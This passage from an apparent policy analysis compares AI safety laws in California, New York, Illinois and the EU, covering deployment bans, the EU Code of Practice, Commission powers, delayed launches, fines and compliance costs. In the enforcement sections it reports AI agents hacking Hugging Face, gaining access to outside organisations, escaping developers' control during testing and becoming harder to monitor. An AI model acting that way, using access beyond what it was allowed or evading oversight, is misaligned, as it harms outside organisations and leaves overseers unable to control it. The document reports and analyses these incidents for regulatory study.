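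Even this bill did not create a licensing system, since developers would not have needed approval before releasing a model. But it left "unreasonable" undefined, and the attorney general could have challenged a developer's own judgement in court and sought an injunction. A judge could then have ordered the developer to hold back or withdraw a model because it was too dangerous.

The prohibition also covered use inside the company. The bill defined "deploy" as using a frontier model or making it available to others, with exceptions for training or developing that model, for evaluating it or other frontier models, and for complying with the law. Using a finished model to help build its successor does not clearly fall under any of these exceptions. On a plain reading, the attorney general could have asked a court to stop researchers from using a sufficiently dangerous model to speed up their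 work on the next one. Such an order could have slowed the growth of AI capabilities as well as product releases.

The amendment replaced the article and removed the ban on deployment, the duty to install safeguards and the attorney general's power under the article to seek an injunction. It also removed the duty to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to replicate the tests, and officials' right to see an almost unredacted copy of the developer's safety protocol on request. "Deploy" now means making a model available to a third party, so internal use no longer counts.

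The old version of New York's law, which banned unreasonably dangerous releases, may have been in force for about a week. It was due to take effect on the ninetieth day after becoming law, around 19 March 2026, but Pozza, Scott and White record that on 27 March Governor Hochul signed the amendment that postponed it.

Legislators had removed other provisions from the New York bill before the governor negotiated her changes. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that drafts included third-party audits and employee protections, which the final act lacks. Neither was in the version that passed in June 2025.

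Illinois legislators kept the audit requirement but revised it. The Daily Herald reports that amendments clarified the auditors' qualifications, the contents of the audit and the protection of proprietary information, and delayed the start from 2027 to 2028. Legislators made these changes in response to concerns from Senate Republicans, the group Secure AI, Anthropic and the state's emergency management agency. The bill then passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

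## What the European Union requires and what it delays

The European Union requires the developers of the most capable models to reduce the risks they find. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. None of the three American states has either provision. But a company does not need the Commission's permission to launch a model in Europe, and other laws have caused most of the best-known delays to European launches.

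### Articles 53 and 55

Article 53 of the AI Act applies to every provider of a general-purpose model, meaning a company that develops such a model and puts it on the EU market. The official online text, the European Commission's *Article 53*, lists four duties. The provider must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the AI Office on request. It must give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training content using the AI Office's template. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model carries systemic risk.

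Apart from the copyright policy, these duties require companies to provide information, and a company can prepare most of the documents while still training the model.

Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the Commission can also designate models itself, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable* explains. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years, and asked the Commission to keep the rules focused on the frontier.

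RGPD's *Article 55* requires these providers to test their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Providers must also "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", report serious incidents, and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity. The duty to mitigate is the largest difference from SB 53, which requires a California developer to describe how it applies safeguards and then do what it described. A provider in the EU that found a serious systemic risk and did not mitigate it would be in breach even if it had disclosed the risk publicly.

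The Commission also learns about models earlier than California does. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider developing a model with systemic risk must notify the Commission. The Act gives the provider two weeks from when the model meets the test, or from when the provider knows that it will. The provider can keep training the model after notifying the Commission, because the notice does not start an approval process.

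These obligations depend on a model being placed on the EU market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide by an association of privacy professionals, notes that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before companies place them on the market. An American company that trained a model and kept it for its own researchers in California would therefore probably have no obligations under the Act for that model. The position is less clear if the company later sells the model in Europe, because Article 55 also mentions risks that stem from development.

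### The Safety and Security chapter, step by step

The Code of Practice turns these short articles into procedures. Its transparency and copyright chapters help companies comply with Article 53, and its third chapter, on safety and security, puts Article 55 into practice. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues set out this third chapter as ten commitments, which cover a model from development through its time on the market.

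A signatory first writes a safety framework that describes how it will assess risks, what safeguards it will add as models become more dangerous, and who is responsible. The framework must also estimate when the company will have a model more dangerous than any it has now. The company must approve the framework internally within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. It must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. The two-week rule could delay a newcomer that left its framework until the last moment, but an established company will already have one.

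While it develops the model, the company runs lighter tests at points that it chooses in advance, such as when the training run reaches a certain amount of computation. Before the model goes on the market, it must carry out a full assessment, beginning with a list of the systemic risks. Four must always be on that list:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over a model
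- large-scale cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

The company must also look for other risks. For each one, it writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, tests the model, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be.

Next the company compares the results with its own criteria for acceptable risk. For the four listed risks, it must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier beyond the model's present abilities. The company must also leave a safety margin, because tests can miss abilities and users can get around safeguards.

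If the risk is acceptable by these criteria, the company may proceed. If it isn't, or if the company can foresee that it soon won't be, Measure 4.2 of the chapter requires the company to reduce the risk before proceeding. The company might restrict access, add safeguards or withdraw a model already on sale, and must then reassess the risks. The measure covers "the development, the making available on the market, and/or the use" of a model, so it could stop a training run or internal use as well as a launch.

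The company then writes a Model Report for the AI Office, which gives the office much more information than American state officials receive. The company must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, state what would undermine that justification, and explain how it decided to go ahead. It must include the test results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The company also outlines its plans for developing the model over the next six months, including any use of other AI models in that work.

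The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, but a signatory can deliver it up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must include the justification for accepting the risks and any information about material changes in the wider risk landscape. This exception covers only the report, so the company must still finish the assessment before the launch.

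When a company deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines its earlier justification, it must finish a new assessment and update the report before offering the changed version. It must also send the AI Office a new report on each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed or a better one will replace it within a month. Some duties are lighter for a model that is no more dangerous than one the company has already assessed. To qualify, the model must score no higher than the older one on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that add no material risk. A model that advances the frontier will usually fail this condition, so the chapter's full duties will usually apply to the models that matter most for the pace of development.

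After releasing a model, signatories must report serious incidents to the AI Office. An initial report is due within two days if the model contributed to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Signatories must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Reporting an incident does not in itself oblige the company to take the model off the market.

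### Who decides that a risk is acceptable

The company writes the criteria, applies them to its own results and decides whether to proceed. Its framework must state whether governments or other outsiders influence that decision, other than through independent evaluations, but the company may answer that they do not.

The AI Office does not approve the framework or the Model Report before a launch. Its opinion affects the timetable only by affecting whether a company gets the 15-day extension. If the office doubted a company's good faith, the company would have to deliver the full report by launch day but could then launch.

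Companies nevertheless have less freedom than under SB 53, which lets a developer set its danger thresholds largely as it likes. A signatory of the code has to justify its tiers to the AI Office, which also has its rivals' frameworks. It must use state-of-the-art tests and, with some exceptions, also have independent external evaluators assess the model. A company with very lax criteria could still go ahead, but it would have given the AI Office a detailed record of its reasons.

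Measure 4.2 comes closer to a gate than anything in the American state laws. Suppose a test halfway through training shows that a signatory's model can break into well-defended computer networks, and the company's security is too weak by its own criteria to protect such a model from theft. To follow the chapter, the company would have to stop or limit the work until its security met those criteria. That would slow frontier development directly, without any official making a decision.

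The measure is weakened because the company sets the criteria that trigger it and because the code is voluntary. If a signatory ignored Measure 4.2, the Commission would have to show that the company had broken the AI Act, most likely the duty to mitigate in Article 55. That duty also binds companies that never signed, though they can argue for a different way of meeting it.

### What the Commission can do since August 2026

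The Commission can now demand information, examine a model and ask for changes.

The European Commission's *Article 91* lets the Commission ask a provider for its documentation and anything else it needs to check compliance, and the provider "shall supply the information requested". If the answers are insufficient, *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise it. The Commission may appoint outside experts and request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. Detailed rules for these evaluations took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

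The European Commission's strongest power under *Article 93* is to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model where "necessary and appropriate". It may also request measures to reduce a risk, but only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. The Commission can fine a provider that does not comply with a request. The clause on bringing a provider into compliance mentions Articles 53 and 54 but not Article 55, so a company accused of poor risk mitigation might argue that the Commission has to complete an evaluation first.

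Article 92 does not mention evaluations before release, and the exclusion for research and prototyping makes it doubtful that the Commission can conduct them, although Stan (2026) wrote in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can. Even if the AI Office examined an unreleased model, none of these articles would require the developer to wait for the result before launching it. A model already on sale can also stay on sale during an evaluation.

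A company can launch a model without the Commission's approval, even though the Commission has the power to withdraw it later. To use that power, the Commission has to find a reason to step in, gather evidence and justify its request. Food safety recalls work in a similar way. An agency can recall a contaminated product, but it does not inspect every recipe before sale, and most manufacturers never deal with its recall team.

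Once the Commission has used the power, though, the effect can be a gate for one company. A provider that had withdrawn a model would presumably need to satisfy the Commission before bringing it back. Article 93 also allows a provider to offer commitments during talks with the AI Office, and the Commission can then make them binding. If a company promised not to release a certain kind of model in Europe until it passed an outside test, the Commission could turn that promise into a legally binding gate. The prospect of a withdrawal might also lead a cautious company to delay a risky launch.

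These powers apply to the EU market. A company that withdrew a model from Europe could keep selling it in the United States and keep using it to build its next model. A recall would have little effect on a model whose weights people had already downloaded.

The AI Office also has few people for this work. Of its 140 staff, 40 work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, while the code's drafters had wanted 100 in the safety unit alone. The scientific panel adds 60 independent experts, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The small staff means that the office examines fewer models closely, but it doesn't delay launches as it would in a licensing system, where models would queue for approval.

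### Who signed, and what the Commission has done

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI as signatories of the code. Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which Soares lists as X, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Meta is still bound by the Act and has to show the Commission by other adequate means that it complies.

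The Commission first used its new powers in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August.

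According to Mondaq, there were two sets of questions. One dealt with safety, security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, says companies with systemic-risk models were also asked about Article 55.

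The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but Article 91 obliges providers of general-purpose models to answer them. Mondaq explains that companies can ignore simple requests about certain AI systems, such as a chatbot built by the company that made the underlying model.

The Commission did not name the recipients at first. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, said it had left out some providers because it was already in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). In October she disclosed at a summit in Dublin that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report, connects the requests to two incidents that summer, in which an OpenAI agent hacked the AI platform Hugging Face and an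 Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. Commission officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before they became public. The AI Office found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient.

Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents at all. One likely reason is that the Act excludes research done before a model is placed on the market, and the models did the damage during the companies' own tests. If the exclusion applied, the Commission would have little control over the stage when developers build and first use frontier models, which matters most for the pace of development.

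According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked the two companies in November for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that newer models are becoming harder to monitor. The same newsletter describes an open letter in which civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to go further by using evaluations, removal from the market and fines. The signatories objected that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves.

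By early December 2026, the Commission had publicly asked questions but had not announced the withdrawal of any model. Virkkunen seems to want companies to be more cautious. In an interview reported by cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, she said that, in her opinion, a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. The Commission said in July that it wanted closer scrutiny of advanced models before they reach Europe, according to eWeek's *EU AI Cybersecurity Plan Brings Model Evaluation Into Enterprise Risk Planning* (2026), but its action plan was mostly recommendations.

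### Delayed European launches

People who say that EU rules slow AI down often point to products that reached Europe late, some of them long after their release elsewhere.

| Product | US release | EU release | Gap | Company's explanation | Main law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | 21 March 2023 | 13 July 2023 | Nearly 4 months | Talks with privacy regulators | Data protection |
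| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | About 18 months | From June 2024, an Irish request to delay training on Europeans' posts | Data protection |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 image-reading models | September 2024 | Licence excludes EU companies and residents | Open-ended | "Unpredictable" European regulation | Data protection |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhone and iPad | 28 October 2024 | 31 March 2025 | 5 months | Duty to open its systems to rivals | Digital Markets Act |
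| Live Translation on Apple's AirPods | September 2025 | December 2025 | About 3 months | Extra engineering for the same duty | Digital Markets Act |
| ChatGPT's Advanced Voice | 24 September 2024 | 22 October 2024 | 4 weeks | No law named in the launch notice | Unclear |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | 9 December 2024 | 28 February 2025 | Nearly 12 weeks | No single law named | Unclear |

The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, accounts for the first three. Ireland's data protection authority supervises Google and Meta because both have their European headquarters there. The authority said in June 2023 that Google had not yet given it an assessment of Bard's effects on privacy, and Google postponed the launch. A year later it asked Meta to delay training on public Facebook and Instagram posts, and Meta replied that it could not launch its assistant in Europe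 for the time being. The request explains only the later part of Meta's delay, since by then the assistant had been available to Americans for almost nine months.

Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that makes the largest technology platforms open some of their features to other companies. The law applies to Apple because its phone business is so large. A company that only develops AI models would not face the same problem.

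OpenAI's two cases are harder to classify. At first it also held both products back from the United Kingdom and Switzerland, which do not apply the AI Act. Both countries have privacy laws similar to the EU's, so data protection may have contributed to the delays, but the company might also have wanted more time to prepare for several sets of European rules.

Six of these seven American launches came before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the seventh was of a headphone feature. A company might have held back a product in anticipation of the duties, but Google, Meta and Apple gave other reasons. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the duties began, and Europeans received it in the same rollout as Americans. A single launch during the year without enforcement is weak evidence that the Act causes no delay, but it shows that a leading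 company could release a model in both markets at once under the new duties.

There may be other cases, since companies sometimes leave Europe out of a first release without explaining why. A more recent gap in access involves models that companies share with selected users. *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the Commission has been relying on negotiated access to American models. For example, Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model. The AI Act does not oblige a company to sell a model in Europe, so this access depends on what the company is willing to offer.

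The Act could also delay launches outside the EU. A signatory has to finish its full risk assessment before it puts a model on the EU market. If it wants to launch everywhere on the same day, and the assessment takes three weeks longer than the testing it would have done anyway, American customers wait three weeks too. A company can avoid this by launching in the United States first.

### Why a late launch need not slow training

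A company usually trains one model for the whole world and has already paid for the training when it decides where to sell it. Meta, for example, had finished its Llama 3.2 models when it excluded Europeans from the licence, and developers elsewhere could download them immediately.

The Irish request to Meta comes closer to affecting development, because it concerned training itself. Meta went without Europeans' public posts for about a year, until May 2025, but continued training on other data. The loss may have made its models worse at European languages and references, as Meta complained at the time, but it didn't stop Meta from training larger ones.

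A late launch could still slow the next model by reducing the money available for it. The size of this effect depends partly on how much of the developer's revenue comes from the EU, a figure that not all leading AI companies publish. The EU produces about a sixth of the world's economic output. Alphabet, Google's parent company, took about 29% of its 2024 revenue from Europe (including the United Kingdom), the Middle East and Africa. A share of 15% to 25% therefore seems plausible for a large American developer, and 20% is a reasonable rough figure for a calculation.

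Suppose a company has $40 billion in annual revenue, earns a fifth of it in the EU, and holds a new model back from Europe for three months. If every European customer stopped paying until the model arrived, the company would lose $2 billion, or 5% of its annual revenue. Most would probably keep paying for the older model. If the company lost 30% of its European sales during those months, it would lose $600 million, or 1.5% of its annual revenue.

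Suppose also that the company spends $20 billion a year on computing for research and training, plans to triple that spending every year, and cuts it by exactly what it loses in Europe. The table shows how far each loss would set the company back, in days or months of planned growth.

| Case | Lost revenue | Cut in research computing | Planned growth lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-month delay, 30% of European sales lost | $600 million | 3% | About 10 days |
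| Three-month delay, all European sales lost | $2 billion | 10% | About 5 weeks |
| Full year without any European sales | $8 billion | 40% | About 5½ months |

These figures are probably too high for a real company. A company with fewer customers also spends less on running its models, and it could use the idle chips for training or for customers elsewhere. If it pays for training with investors' money, it might not cut its training budget, although investors could invest less if they thought the European market had closed permanently.

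Lost European sales would noticeably slow frontier development only if the delay were long or permanent, customers refused older models, and the company could not replace the money. The loss would also have to affect most of the leading developers. If only one fell behind, a rival that had launched in Europe on time could take its customers and spend the revenue on its own training run.

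## Penalties and compliance costs against developers' budgets

The maximum fine for one violation of the state laws equals a few minutes' revenue for a leading AI company. Filing a document costs less than the fine, but the fine gives the company little financial reason to hold back a valuable model. European fines can be hundreds or even thousands of times larger. Compliance probably costs a large company more than an occasional state fine, but very little compared with its spending on computing.

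### The maximum fines

In California, only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, which can reach $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. The California Legislature's final text of the law lists the grounds: failing to publish or send a required document, making a banned false statement, failing to report a critical safety incident, and breaking the company's own safety framework. Only large frontier developers have to pay these penalties. Smaller frontier developers also have reporting duties, but SB 53 sets no fine for neglecting them.

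Late amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Legislature's floor analysis, *Senate Third Reading* (2025). The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups still objected to a fine that large "for a possible paperwork error" and asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes. The final law includes no such period, though a court that weighs severity should set the fine for a clerical error far below the maximum.

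New York's attorney general can seek $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but only from large frontier developers, under the New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the original act had set $10 million and $30 million. The New York Law Journal (2025) called the lower penalties "modest" and reported that the governor had pressed for the reduction. Illinois also chose the lower amounts, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Illinois can also fine developers for missing an audit, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

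Article 101 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must show that the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently, and must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. Alphabet's revenue in 2024 was about $350 billion, so the maximum fine based on that year would have been about $10.5 billion if the Commission counted the whole group.

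As of early December 2026, neither California nor the Commission appears to have fined anyone under these rules. California has had almost a year to do so and the Commission four months, while New York and Illinois cannot start until 2027. California sued OpenAI on 16 November over its agents' attack on Hugging Face (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026), but the front page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53.

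### What counts as one violation

SB 53 does not define a violation or say whether a continuing breach counts as a new violation each day. Suppose a company's framework promises outside testing before every release. The company releases a model without the tests, claims in its transparency report that it followed the framework, and keeps the model on sale for 90 days. If a court treated all of this as one violation, the company would pay at most $1 million. If the court counted the broken promise and the false claim separately, the maximum would be $2 million. If it counted the broken promise once for each day the model was on sale, the maximum would be at least $90 million.

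Counting violations daily would be hard to defend, because legislators who want daily fines usually write them into the law. The New York State Senate's *Violations and remedies*, which covers social media companies, sets a fine of up to $15,000 "per violation per day" and lists the failures that count as a new violation each day. The RAISE Act itself sets a daily fine of $1,000 for a missing or false disclosure statement, but its main penalty clause has no daily wording. A developer could argue that legislators left it out on purpose.

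The attorney general could respond that a fine should keep growing while a breach continues, because SB 53 requires courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes, and a fine that stops growing gives a company little reason to end the breach. A court might also treat a long breach as more severe, but it could then raise the fine only to the $1 million cap. New York's wording also leaves unclear whether the $3 million maximum applies to any second violation or only after a court has penalized the first.

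The lawsuit against OpenAI shows how much a penalty can depend on the way violations are counted. California is seeking $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Eighty violations would cost the company $200,000, less than two minutes of its reported revenue. But courts can count misleading statements instead of incidents. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The penalty was only $1,250 per violation, but the company had made a very large number of deceptive communications. SB 53's maximum per violation is 400 times what California is seeking from OpenAI, so even a modest count could produce a serious total.

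### Comparing a fine with a week's delay

Suppose a company is about to launch a model and realizes it needs another week to run tests it promised in its framework. It can finish the tests and launch late, or launch on time and violate its framework.

If the company earns $70 billion a year, it earns about $192 million a day, so $1 million is about eight minutes of revenue. A fine of 3% would be $2.1 billion, or about eleven days of revenue. The $70 billion assumption is close to a figure Axios reported for OpenAI in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026), which relied on unnamed sources.

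A week's delay costs much less than a week's revenue, because most customers keep paying for the existing models. If the company loses 1% of the week's revenue because some customers postpone buying or switch to a rival, the loss is about $13 million, or 13 times California's maximum penalty for one violation.

The company's expected fine is the chance that it has to pay, multiplied by the number of violations and the fine for each. The table assumes the company pays the maximum whenever the authorities catch it, so real fines would usually be lower.

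| Case | Maximum fine | Chance of paying | Expected fine | Compared with the $13 million delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | 100% | $1 million | Delay costs 13 times as much |
| California, one violation | $1 million | 10% | $100,000 | Delay costs about 130 times as much |
| California, ten violations | $10 million | 50% | $5 million | Delay costs nearly 3 times as much |
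| California, a new violation on each of 90 days | $90 million | 25% | $22.5 million | Fine costs nearly twice as much |
| New York, ten violations | $28 million | 50% | $14 million | About equal |
| EU, 3% of $70 billion | $2.1 billion | 5% | $105 million | Fine costs 8 times as much |
| EU, 3% of $20 billion | $600 million | 1% | $6 million | Delay costs twice as much |

The last row matters for fast-growing companies because the EU calculates its maximum fine from the previous year's turnover. A company that earned $20 billion last year and now earns at an annual rate of $70 billion would face a maximum of about three days' current revenue. Even so, a 3% chance of paying that fine would make the delay cheaper. In California, the delay would become cheaper at 14 violations if the company were certain to pay the maximum for each, and at about 135 if it had a 10% chance of paying.

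The result depends heavily on the 1% assumption. If the delay put only 0.1% of revenue at risk, it would cost $1.3 million, and a single Californian fine would nearly match it. If a rival were about to launch and the company risked losing 5% of its revenue for three weeks, the delay would cost about $200 million. The cuts to maximum fines also affect the result. Under the 1% assumption, a company with a 50% chance of incurring New York's original $30 million maximum fine for a repeat violation would have found it cheaper to wait the week.

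A company's chance of getting caught depends on which duty it breaches. Anyone can see that it has released a model without a transparency report, but perhaps only its employees know that it skipped a test. California's attorney general planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). The legislature's analysts expected enforcement staff for SB 53 to cost at least the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, which would not pay for many investigators.

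Officials can also have trouble getting information after they start investigating. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI in late September. In its complaint seven weeks later, the department alleged that the company had answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI said it had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

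A company may have reasons to obey besides fines. California is also asking the court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from practices the state considers risky. This could cost OpenAI far more than $1 million, but the state bases those demands on older laws. In Europe, the Commission can restrict a model, which could also cost the developer more than a fine.

A company does not need such threats to complete most of the paperwork. Reporting tests it has already run might cost a few hundred thousand dollars in staff time, so even a modest chance of a $1 million fine, together with the embarrassment, makes compliance the sensible choice. The fine deters least when compliance would mean holding back a finished model.

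### What compliance costs

There is no official estimate of what the state laws cost developers. The fiscal section of the legislature's SB 53 analysis covers only the costs to the state. It estimates that the Office of Emergency Services' work would cost perhaps the low millions of dollars a year and the Department of Technology's reviews perhaps hundreds of thousands. The trade groups told legislators that the bill would impose "significant costs" on responsible developers, but their published objections gave no amount. Anthropic's existing practices suggest that the additional cost to that company is small, but they provide little evidence about the cost to companies with weaker safety programmes.

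The best-known official EU figures date from 2021, when the Commission proposed the AI Act. It estimated that complying with the rules for high-risk systems would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a system worth about €170,000, plus another €3,000 to €7,500 for checking compliance. Legislators added rules for general-purpose models only later, so the estimate is a poor guide to the cost of testing a frontier model for its ability to help build weapons.

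As a rough estimate, suppose a company assigns ten people to the documents, legal reviews and state filings, at $600,000 each a year including overheads. It also pays an auditor $2 million a year and contributes $2 million a year to the running costs of New York's office. The total is $10 million a year. If the company spends $20 billion a year on computing for research and training, as in the earlier example of lost European sales, compliance costs equal 0.05% of that budget.

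Testing and safeguards cost much more than paperwork. Suppose the laws lead the company to spend another $190 million on specialists, outside evaluators and computing for tests. Its total compliance bill would then be $200 million, or 1% of its computing budget. If it cut computing by that amount while planning to triple its spending every year, it would fall about three days behind its planned growth. Most leading companies would do much of this testing anyway, so the laws' effect should be smaller. The largest companies have also raised more than enough from investors to cover such costs. California AI companies attracted $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to an August report cited by the Los Angeles Times.

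The financial cost understates the burden, however, because a company cannot quickly hire more people who know how to test a model for dangerous abilities. Suppose it has 60 such specialists, and ten of them spend a month preparing the report for each of five releases a year. The reports take 50 of the team's 720 working months, or about 7%. Even though the financial cost hardly matters, the lost time could delay a release if the company waits for the tests to finish, or the specialists may test less thoroughly if it keeps the launch date. The extra work is smaller for a company that already writes system cards.

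Incident reports can take staff away from urgent work. The trade groups pointed out that a company may not know all the facts within 15 days, and New York allows only 72 hours. SB 53 lets a company amend its report later, but engineers may still have to explain an incident to lawyers and executives while trying to contain it. Senior managers also have to review frameworks and approve public statements that could expose the company to a penalty. But losing a few days of an executive's time would slow frontier development only if a major training or release decision were waiting for that person.

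### Smaller developers

Fines and compliance costs take a larger share of revenue at a company just above the $500 million threshold. For a company with annual revenue of $510 million, a $1 million fine is about 17 hours of revenue, compared with eight minutes in the earlier example. The same $10 million compliance programme would take 2% of its revenue, compared with about 0.01% for the $70 billion company. A smaller company would probably need fewer people, but it must still write a full framework and, in Illinois, hire an auditor.

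The fees that fund New York's office could add to the difference. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires large developers to pay "pro rata shares" but does not specify whether costs are divided equally or by revenue. If the office cost $10 million a year and five companies paid equally, even the smallest would owe $2 million a year, twice the maximum fine for a first violation.

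California legislators partly addressed these concerns by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and dropping a plan for independent audits starting in 2030. The trade groups objected to any test based on company size. They cited the governor's own working group, which had warned that small developers can build risky models and that such tests may cover large companies merely exploring AI. Affiliates' revenue counts toward the threshold, so a small laboratory owned by a large group can be subject to the full duties.

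More companies may pass the computing threshold soon. Mondaq's *California's New Regulations For Developers Of Frontier AI Models* (2025) cites a projection of about 30 models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Many of their developers could still fall below the revenue threshold and avoid the state fines. The EU gives small companies less protection, since its maximum fine is €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million and 3% of turnover for larger ones. A provider with a turnover of €100 million could in theory owe 15% of it, although the Commission must keep its fines proportionate.

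These costs could slow a smaller company's next model. If the company with $510 million in revenue spent $500 million a year on computing, planned to triple that every year, and took the whole $10 million from its computing budget, it would fall about a week behind its plan. This delay would slow the frontier only if the company were among those building the best models, and most developers at the frontier earn far more. The cost might make it harder for a newcomer to catch up, which is why some people expect compliance costs to protect established companies.

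## Safety frameworks that developers write and can rewrite

SB 53 requires large developers in California to follow the safety frameworks they publish, but a developer can withdraw a promise before breaking it. It doesn't need anyone's permission, as long as it publishes the new text and explains the change.

### How a promise becomes a legal duty

Suppose a company's framework says it will pause training on any model that can break into well-defended computer networks until certain safeguards are in place. If its testers find during training that a new model can do this, and the company continues without the safeguards, it breaches its duty under SB 53 to "comply with" its framework, even though the law itself has no rule about hacking or pausing.

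To win a penalty, the attorney general would have to show that the promise covered the model, that the model had reached the threshold, and that the company went ahead anyway. A promise about training matters more for the pace of development than one about release, but it is harder to enforce because outsiders can see a release but not a training run.

In the California Legislature's text, the good-faith exception applies only to the ban on misleading statements. A company that honestly misread its own framework could therefore still breach its duty to comply with it.

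SB 53 binds a company to the framework it publishes to satisfy the law, but the company may make its best-known promises in another document. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out when it will hold back a model, but OpenAI also has a Frontier Governance Framework, according to a record of policy changes by ConductAtlas (2026). News reports have described the legal position inconsistently. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, wrote that OpenAI's safety commitments were now legally binding in California. Five months later Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, called the Preparedness Framework a voluntary commitment.

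A company that publicly claims to follow its voluntary policy when it doesn't may break SB 53's ban on misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. But it could openly drop a promise from that policy without changing the framework that the law requires it to follow.

### Changing the framework

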